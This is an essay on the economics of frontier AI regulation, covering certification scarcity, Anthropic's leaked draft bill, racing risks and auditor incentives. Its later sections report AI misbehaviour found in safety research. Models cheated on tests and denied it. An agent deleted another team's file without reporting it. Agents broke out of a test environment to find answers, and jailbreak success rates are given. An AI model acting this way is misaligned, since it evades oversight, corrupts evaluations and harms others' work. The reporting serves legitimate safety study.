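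Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, as one would expect of a company concerned about safety. The policy could still make certification scarcer, because an evaluator who works permanently inside one company isn't available to assess another. Five companies with teams of ten would occupy 50 experts, about half the number of technical staff that Britain's AI Security Institute has reported. An entrant might then wait longer for a review, although nobody had intended that.

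The effect of a slowdown on competition depends on who has to slow down. A limit on only the most advanced models lets the companies behind narrow the gap, while an equal slowdown for every company keeps the leader ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei hoped that coordination would let companies do more safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage may be necessary to get companies to agree, but it would also benefit their shareholders.

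### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, but the bill differed from the framework on several important points.

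The draft required outside evaluations of frontier models by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, but it set no standards for evaluators and did not require them to have a licence. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them later. The draft no longer included the rating and assignment system, and AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

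The power to block a model was also narrow. Officials would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but the report alone would not take the model off the market. To do that, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

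The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model first and justify doing so afterwards.

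Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It would have gone further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The audit market would then have its own version of Akerlof's lemons problem, because buyers could not tell a careful auditor's certificate from a careless one's.

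### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered critics of the company's draft bill within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints his answer, with objections, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the company would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

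Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that officials must be able to take a model down at once and argue about it later, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. He also pointed out that the evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside the company. Cimino defended the damage threshold as a copy of California's but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it.

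In the December post, Amodei took responsibility for the draft's wording on state laws and for making the text look like a complete bill. He also said he had never read it, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, whereas he had rewritten parts of SB 1047 himself. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle what the company wanted, since an early draft can also influence what legislators treat as a reasonable starting point.

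### Why the draft would not have protected a rent

A company that wanted certificates to be scarce would have written almost the opposite bill. If evaluators can certify themselves, there can be as many as anyone wants to hire. The fourth provider could find one in days instead of waiting nine months, and each incumbent would lose its rent of $144,000 a month. Evaluations would also cost less, making entry even easier.

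The court procedure would have protected competitors' models as much as Anthropic's, whereas an incumbent seeking a barrier to entry would want officials to be able to keep a newcomer's model off the market on thin evidence. Overriding the Illinois law would also have removed a source of demand for auditors, and with it the chance that an auditor shortage would hold back smaller firms.

Weak evaluators, a high burden of proof for the government and limits on state law all make sense for a company that wants less regulation. But the Commerce Department had also suspended Anthropic's two best models in June, which gave the company a more specific reason to be wary of the officials who would apply the rules, even if it wanted strict rules. Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company that an unpredictable administration had targeted.

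The draft, however, would have only partly protected Anthropic against a repeat of June, because the Commerce Department had relied on export controls, which Cimino said the bill would not replace. Some parts of the draft were stronger. Hashim found its provisions on company security better than those in the FRONTIER Act, and it included measures for dealing with failures to contain a model and with AI that automates AI research. A company interested only in avoiding regulation could have left these provisions out.

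### What Amodei and Altman proposed in November

A month after the leak, Amodei publicly took a position close to the one his critics had demanded. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

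The essay also said that federal law should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both points. The position on lawsuits matters for scarcity rents because a legal shield like the one in California's failed SB 813 is one of the easiest ways to make a certificate valuable, and Amodei rejected it.

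Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills meant to restrain China's AI development, including one on chip security. That request could be worth more to Anthropic than any shortage of certificates. In the economic model, incumbents had more reason to restrict the cheap foreign service than to restrict a fourth certified firm, and Chinese AI models are the closest real equivalent of that service. Amodei has a serious security argument for limiting China's access to chips, and it isn't wrong just because Anthropic would benefit commercially.

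In OpenAI's own plan, offered on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would bind the leading companies first, as one would expect if the proposal were motivated by safety, and competitors below the limits could catch up.

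The effect of the limits would depend heavily on how they measured ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that developers could easily game perplexity and that it missed much of what makes models capable. Kaplan may be right on the technical point, but each company would benefit from a measure that made its own models look less advanced, so an independent body should probably choose the measure.

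### Could a slowdown be an illegal agreement?

Customers may be worse off when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, whatever the competitors' motive. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

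American law treats asking the government for a rule differently from agreeing on one privately. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against their competitors in trucking, the Supreme Court held that competition law generally doesn't forbid such campaigns, even if the aim is to harm a rival. So companies can lawfully ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development. But in 1978 the court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. If AI companies privately agreed to delay their models, a sincere concern for safety might not protect them. The subscribers would first have to prove that the companies had made an agreement and didn't just hold similar opinions.

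The companies disagreed about whether they needed protection from competition law. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and his September essay acknowledged that some coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most competition experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

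An exemption could slow progress. It could also let a few companies, while discussing which safety tests to require, settle on tests that entrants would struggle to pass. A government observer, published minutes and the inclusion of smaller developers in the talks would reduce the second risk.

### Who accuses AI companies of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that the charge reappeared in a leaked draft order, which blamed laws in California and Colorado on advocates of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

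Sacks later wrote that the leaked bill's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold is low for a frontier model. The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025, and training gets cheaper every year. The June framework addresses this with its revenue and spending tests, so Sacks's warning applies only if a law leaves those out or if spending $1 billion on AI becomes ordinary.

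Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, point out that a duty to be able to shut models down is much harder on open developers. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Critics of SB 1047 made this point until legislators narrowed the duty. When Amodei described his lobbying in December 2026, some readers accused him of trying to suppress open models that threaten Anthropic's business, 凤凰网 reported. One of them, Alexey Fateev, wrote that everything Amodei did was meant to win Anthropic power over who may develop AI.

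Anthropic competes with open models, which gives it a motive. But the leaked draft is poor evidence for the charge, because it would have made an open competitor's model harder to block too. Public releases also raise a real safety problem, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted such accusations when Amodei published the June proposals. The accusations continued after the leak showed that the company had privately asked for something weaker. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a cool reception for the November essay outside Anthropic, and Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. Anthropic's critics now disagree about whether it wants too much regulation or too little.

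Researchers who study regulatory capture have tended to worry that it will lead to too little regulation. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) were mainly concerned that industry influence would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. The lobbying against SB 1047 fits that concern better than it fits Stigler's account of industries that seek barriers to entry.

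### What the lobbying figures show

Federal law requires organisations to report what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. OpenAI reported about $0.3 million in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported about $0.3 million, $0.7 million and $3 million in the same years. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, reported more than $24 million in 2024.

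These reports list the bills and subjects that lobbyists worked on but don't have to include the company's position on them. They also leave out state lobbying and donations to political groups, which can be much larger. Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026, more than six times what it had spent on federal lobbying the year before.

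The largest known sums have therefore gone into a fight over whether to regulate AI at all. In the model of three and four firms, the incumbents pooled their money to keep an entrant out, but in this fight people with a stake in two of the leading companies have been funding opposite sides.

### What public positions cannot reveal

A company's public position is weak evidence of its motives when it gives up little by taking that position. It can endorse a bill that it expects to fail, or ask for a strict law in an essay while its lobbyists ask for a milder one. Anthropic asked for strong evaluators in June, circulated a draft with weak ones by autumn and asked for strong ones again in November. That could mean that its public statements were insincere, that its policy staff were looking for something Congress would pass, or that people within the company wanted different things.

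Few AI companies need a certificate yet, so most have no rent from certification to protect. A company that argues for less regulation today might defend the same regulation once it has paid to comply and its competitors have not. Similarly, taxi drivers gained a reason to care about the number of medallions when they borrowed money to buy one.

No leading AI company appears to have publicly opposed increasing certification capacity, and Anthropic has asked governments to fund an increase. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody has yet asked an incumbent to accept more certifiers while a queue was keeping a competitor out. Drug companies did pay for more reviewers, but largely because their own products were waiting. A better test would be how an AI company responds to a specific proposal, such as a fee to hire more evaluators or the approval of a new IVO, when its own model is already certified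 and a competitor's is not.

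## The safety case for high barriers to frontier AI

A company that profits from a shortage of certificates may still be right that few companies should deploy frontier AI. Of the four main safety arguments for high barriers, some support a demanding test that any number of companies could pass, and others support a limit on the number of companies, which is what creates scarcity rents.

### Damage that no company could pay for

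If courts made AI companies pay for all the harm they caused, the companies would have a good reason to prevent it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 article, the economist Steven Shavell explained why this fails when the harm exceeds what a company owns. The company can't lose more than it has, so it treats any larger disaster as if it cost only that much. As a result, it takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity.

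Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company with $10 billion in assets expects to pay only $10 million a year in damages without the safeguard. The company would buy it only if it had at least $50 billion to lose.

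The argument also assumes that a regulator can tell which precautions are worthwhile. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell concluded that regulation works better than lawsuits when companies can't pay for the harm or victims are unlikely to sue, and worse when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does. Frontier AI meets the conditions on both sides. A disaster could bankrupt the developer, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. But the developer also knows far more about its model than any official does.

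The best objection is that none of this requires limiting the number of companies. Every developer could face the same test or be required to carry insurance. The problem is somewhat worse for small entrants, because they have less to lose, but it doesn't disappear for large incumbents. If an engineered epidemic killed a million people, and each death counted as a $10 million loss, the damage would be $10 trillion, which is more than any AI company could pay.

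### More companies, more chances of an accident

Suppose each company that deploys a frontier model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that these chances are independent. With *n* companies, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3 per cent for three companies, 3.9 per cent for four and 9.6 per cent for ten.

A larger group of companies is also more likely to include one with bad judgement. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. If each company independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous kind of model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 27 per cent with three companies and 65 per cent with ten.

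However, a newcomer may take most of its users from existing firms. In the model of three and four firms, the fourth takes 12,000 of its 16,000 users from the incumbents, so total use grows only from 60,000 to 64,000 users. If every 20,000 users bring a 1 per cent risk, the fourth firm raises the total risk from 3 per cent to about 3.2 per cent, instead of 3.9 per cent.

How much the number of AI companies affects risk depends on the danger. Thieves can target every company that has a frontier model, so the risk of stolen weights grows with the number of companies. Harm from ordinary mistakes grows with the number of users. Criminals who want help with a weapon can look for the provider with the weakest safeguards, so one careless company may matter more than several careful ones.

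The calculation also treats all companies as equally dangerous. Three companies with a 3 per cent risk each produce a combined risk of 8.7 per cent, slightly more than nine companies with a 1 per cent risk each. A limit on numbers could therefore increase the combined risk if the more dangerous companies got the places. If the companies train their models in similar ways, one hidden flaw could affect every model at once, so an additional company would add less risk than the formula implies.

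### Racing to release first

Competition may also make each company less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how careful to be, but care slows it down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster. In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team win more than skill does. Teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, so publishing the results of capability tests could make a disaster more likely.

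A simpler example shows how more competitors can leave less time for testing. Suppose each company will finish its next model at a random time during the year. On average, the leader will finish 12/(*n* + 1) months before the runner-up, which is three months with three companies, 2.4 months with four and about one month with ten. The leader can spend this time on extra tests and still release first, so adding a fourth company to a field of three shortens the time for extra tests by about 18 days.

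Companies have responded to this pressure in different ways. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents with misbehaving models in 2026.

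AI companies sell repeatedly to the same customers, who may leave after an accident, whereas the racing model assumes a single prize for finishing first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a market with repeated sales. The businesses that buy access to the provider's model could be, for example, travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it win customers from other agencies. As a result, the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit.

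Adding more agencies leaves each with fewer sales from which to recover the cost of safety training, so each wants less of it. Suppose that products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and that doubling the safety training halves the cost of the remaining accidents. Under the paper's formula, going from three agencies to four would then reduce the safety training each agency wants for its chatbot by about 6 per cent. But the provider has more reason to invest in its own safety work when it has more customers, because one improvement to the underlying model helps every agency. With enough agencies, this effect outweighs the reduction in each agency's safety training.

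The paper models only one AI provider, so it can't show what would happen if a fourth entered the market. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the harm from accidents falls on the businesses using the AI model, through fines or damage to their reputations. The racing model includes a catastrophe but leaves out customers who pay for safety. Both models could apply to the same company, which might work hard to prevent bad legal advice and still neglect precautions against an epidemic.

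### Rents that buy caution

A scarcity rent could make a company more careful, because a firm with a valuable licence has more to lose. The best evidence comes from banking. When the government insures deposits, a bank's owners keep the profits from risky loans that succeed, while the insurer bears much of the loss if the bank fails. Owners who would lose a valuable bank charter if the bank failed have a reason to avoid such loans.

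In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced the value of American bank charters and led banks to take more risks. Banks with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. But these are correlations, and good management could make a bank both valuable and safe.

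The same reasoning applies to the model of AI providers. With three firms, each earns $4.8 million a year, so investors who want a 10 per cent return would value it at $48 million. With four, each is worth about $31 million. Suppose skipping a safety check saves a firm $400,000 but creates a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would destroy the business. With three firms, the expected loss is $480,000, which is more than the saving, so each firm does the check, but with four it falls to about $307,000 and each firm skips it.

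*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, by Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz (2000), examines this problem in banking. Making banks hold more capital puts more of the owners' money at risk, but it also reduces future profits and therefore the value of the charter the owners are trying to keep. The paper therefore favours combining capital rules with limits on the interest banks can offer depositors, which would protect profits from competition. By analogy, an expensive AI test could weaken some of the caution that comes from high profits.

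John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in 2005, in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, that this approach overlooked the borrowers. Banks with few competitors charge more for loans. A business that owes more interest has to earn more to make a profit, so it chooses a riskier project and is more likely to default. Having fewer banks could therefore make the banking system riskier. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo added in 2010 that high interest rates also bring in income from the borrowers who repay, which helps banks absorb losses. In their model, the risk of bank failure generally falls at first as banks enter a concentrated market, then rises if many more enter.

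AI customers can also take more risks when prices are high. A business that pays $40 a user instead of $36 may save money by checking the system's work less often or switching to a cheaper, less safe model. When Fable 5 went offline in June, for example, some companies replaced it with cheap Chinese models.

The argument also depends on whether a careless company would lose its licence. If hospitals and government agencies rely on only three providers, closing one would cause serious disruption, so a regulator might hesitate to revoke its licence. Companies earning the rents that are supposed to make them cautious would then be partly protected from punishment.

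A profitable company can afford precautions that a struggling one can't, but Anthropic made commercially costly choices without a scarce certificate to protect its profits. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed strict biological safeguards and the delay of a Mythos model among those choices.

### When keeping a firm out is worth it

In the model, excluding the fourth provider benefits society only if its expected external harm exceeds the $72,000 a month, or $864,000 a year, that it would add to total surplus. If the only danger were an accident costing $1 billion, exclusion would be justified when the provider's annual chance of causing one was above about 1 in 1,160. For a $100 billion accident, the threshold is about 1 in 116,000. A tiny risk can therefore justify exclusion, but nobody knows how to measure a risk that small in an AI company. The model's market is also tiny. If a fourth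 provider were worth $10 billion a year to society, exclusion would be justified only if the provider raised the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than one percentage point.

The safety case for excluding the fourth firm depends on how much harm its entry would add, because many of its customers would otherwise use an incumbent. Suppose each user of an incumbent's system causes $5 of external harm a month, and each user of the fourth firm's system causes $2. Total monthly harm falls from $300,000 to $272,000 when the fourth firm enters, even though more people use AI. Excluding the firm would cost society $72,000 in lost surplus and $28,000 in extra harm.

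Now suppose the newcomer causes $5 of harm per user, while the incumbents cause $2. Its entry raises harm by $56,000 a month, which is still less than the $72,000 gain, so it is worth admitting. This calculation would not apply if the harm came from a single catastrophe that one company could cause regardless of how many users it had.

### A test compared with a queue

The break-even concerns one known applicant, while a certifier faces many applicants whose safety is uncertain. Suppose 20 companies apply and four are unsafe. Each safe company is worth 10 to society if it gets in. Each unsafe one that gets in causes a net harm of 30, or 100 in a more dangerous case.

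An imperfect test stops three of the four unsafe companies, but also four of the 16 safe ones. A long queue stops half of each group because companies run out of money while they wait. The table compares these barriers with letting everyone in.

| Barrier | Unsafe firms stopped | Safe firms stopped | Net benefit at a harm of 30 | Net benefit at a harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 of 4 | 4 of 16 | +50 | +260 |
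| Queue | 2 of 4 | 8 of 16 | −20 | +120 |
| Complete ban | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 | −40 | +240 |
| Test, then a queue that stops half of those who pass | 3.5 of 4 on average | 10 of 16 | +5 | +250 |

If each unsafe company causes 30 of harm, the test prevents 90 of harm and loses 40 of benefits, while the queue prevents 60 and loses 80. If each causes 100, the queue also does more good than harm, so a shortage of certifiers can make people safer. But the queue still does less good than the test. It lets in eight safe companies and two unsafe ones, the same proportion as among the applicants, while the test lets in 12 safe companies and one unsafe one.

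A queue that admits companies at random, without regard to safety, is worth having only when the harm from an unsafe company is above 40, and above that level a complete ban does even better. Anyone who defends a random queue on safety grounds should therefore explain why any company in it should be admitted.

Adding a queue to the test makes sense only if the harm from an unsafe company is above 120. After the test, 12 safe companies and one unsafe one remain. Stopping half of them costs 60 in lost benefits and prevents half of the harm from the unsafe company. With a weaker test that caught only two of the four unsafe companies, the threshold would fall to 60.

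The safety case for scarcity is strongest when harm is very large and tests are poor. If tests are good, a licence can protect people without greatly limiting the number of providers, as midwife licensing seems to have done.

### Can assessors tell which models are safe?

Recent assessments of Anthropic suggest that tests for the most serious dangers are still weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examined the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It based its case on eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It acknowledged, as one limitation, that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

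Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, reviewed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

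The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer with only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

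METR had more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study published in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. Such secrecy may slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't check how much each purpose mattered.

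In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a company and a well-informed evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a licence that depends on such a threshold will lead to disputes.

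Outside reviews are still useful. When METR (2026) examined the same part of Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests and experience with the model also pointed to a low risk.

Cotra argues that the main problem is the underlying science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found related behaviour when it gave five frontier models a set of cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would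 not admit it when asked.

In the example with 20 applicants, a test for loss of control might miss more than one unsafe company in four. That is a serious argument for limiting how many companies deploy the most capable models, but it doesn't justify choosing the incumbents. When METR assessed an incumbent, it couldn't confidently rule out misalignment there either. If limited ability is the main reason to think current models are safe, limits on deployment should depend on what a model can do and apply to incumbents' next models as well as to newcomers' models.

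### How much established companies differ

Tests of less extreme behaviour are more advanced, and they show that an established name is a poor guide to safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test on Gray Swan's tracker puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

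The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two with the highest rates also came from large incumbents. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Rates also varied widely within Google, whose newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. A certificate for Google as a company would do very little to help a buyer choose among these models.

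The tracker also measures how often people can get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Gray Swan puts the chance of success in one attempt at 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who tried each model once would have about a 9 per cent chance of success, if the two attempts were independent. Additional providers increase this risk, and those with weak safeguards increase it more. Requiring Neon's safeguards to match Astra's would reduce the combined chance to under 6 per cent without removing either company from the market.

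Cheating on ordinary office tasks is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the two may be connected. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes that connection, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's newest models now have the lowest cheating rates, which is encouraging, but the company's size and experience did not prevent the break-in.

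The tracker can't show whether entrants are more dangerous than incumbents, because most of the models in these results come from well-known developers. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The same tests could compare the two groups if the sample included enough entrants.

### Models that anyone can download

A national barrier can restrict access to a dangerous AI capability only while people can't get it elsewhere. Open-weight models limit how long that lasts, because US law can't stop developers in other countries, such as the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, from releasing them.

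This raises the break-even harm for the fourth provider. Suppose the certifier keeps its model off the market for nine months because of a dangerous ability, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears after three. Exclusion then prevents harm for only three months but loses $72,000 of surplus a month for all nine, or $648,000 in total. The harm would have to exceed $216,000 a month to justify exclusion, three times the original figure. Users could turn to the free model, which would recover some of the lost surplus and lower that threshold. If the open-weight model was already available, keeping the fourth firm out would prevent very little misuse.

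A barrier could push users towards models with weaker safeguards. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in the cheating test. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, people tried to make 24 models break their rules. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL broke them in 11.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. A government can stop its own hospitals and banks from using a model like Nemotron, but it can do much less about a criminal who has already downloaded it.

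The delay can still be valuable, depending on the danger. Even in three months, software companies could use the restricted model to find and fix flaws in their products before criminals had an equally good one. Biological weapons are a harder case, because developing a vaccine and vaccinating a whole population usually takes much longer.

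## Ways to widen entry without weakening the safety test

Licensing more certifiers can ease a shortage, but certifiers that compete for customers can win them by being lenient. A company with a dangerous model has a strong incentive to look for the most lenient one.

### When certifiers compete for customers

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and leaves most of the testing to licensed private garages. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. For each extra competitor within 0.2 miles, a garage's pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this increase meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed.

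The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars. A satisfied owner may come back for repairs that cost far more than the test. Garages that tested only company fleets had no such customers to win, and they did not become more lenient when they had more competitors nearby. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

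Competition did little harm where the test was hard to manipulate. A mechanic can erase fault codes from a car's computer, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks to unfinished. The rules allowed two unfinished self-checks on cars from before 2001 but only one on newer cars, so erasing codes was harder to get away with on the newer cars. Extra competitors raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. An AI test with secret questions and automatic scoring would leave less room for leniency than a general opinion about a company's safety practices.

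Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings predicted defaults less well. In one calculation, low-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as high-rated ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was small, but 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

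One explanation is that the older agencies expected lower future profits and so had less reason to protect their reputations. Keeley made a similar argument about banks. If this explanation is right, some of the rent certifiers earn from their own scarcity helps keep them honest.

The link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined it and found none after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Supervision may matter more than the number of rating agencies. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to gain customers.

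### What happened when polluters couldn't choose their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have a yearly environmental audit. For years they chose and paid their own auditors. A report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

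- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors from a common pool, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the cost of the work.
- They sent engineers to repeat 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors about 50 per cent more than the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut that to about 6 per cent. For particulates, 59 per cent of factories were breaking the limit, but ordinary audits caught only 7 per cent, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). The factories with the new audits also cut their emissions by 28 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

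Some auditing firms worked in both groups, and during the same season they reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so Gujarat's problem was not simply bad auditors. The state already had rules that might have been expected to keep auditors honest, including a limit of three consecutive years with one client and the threat of losing certification.

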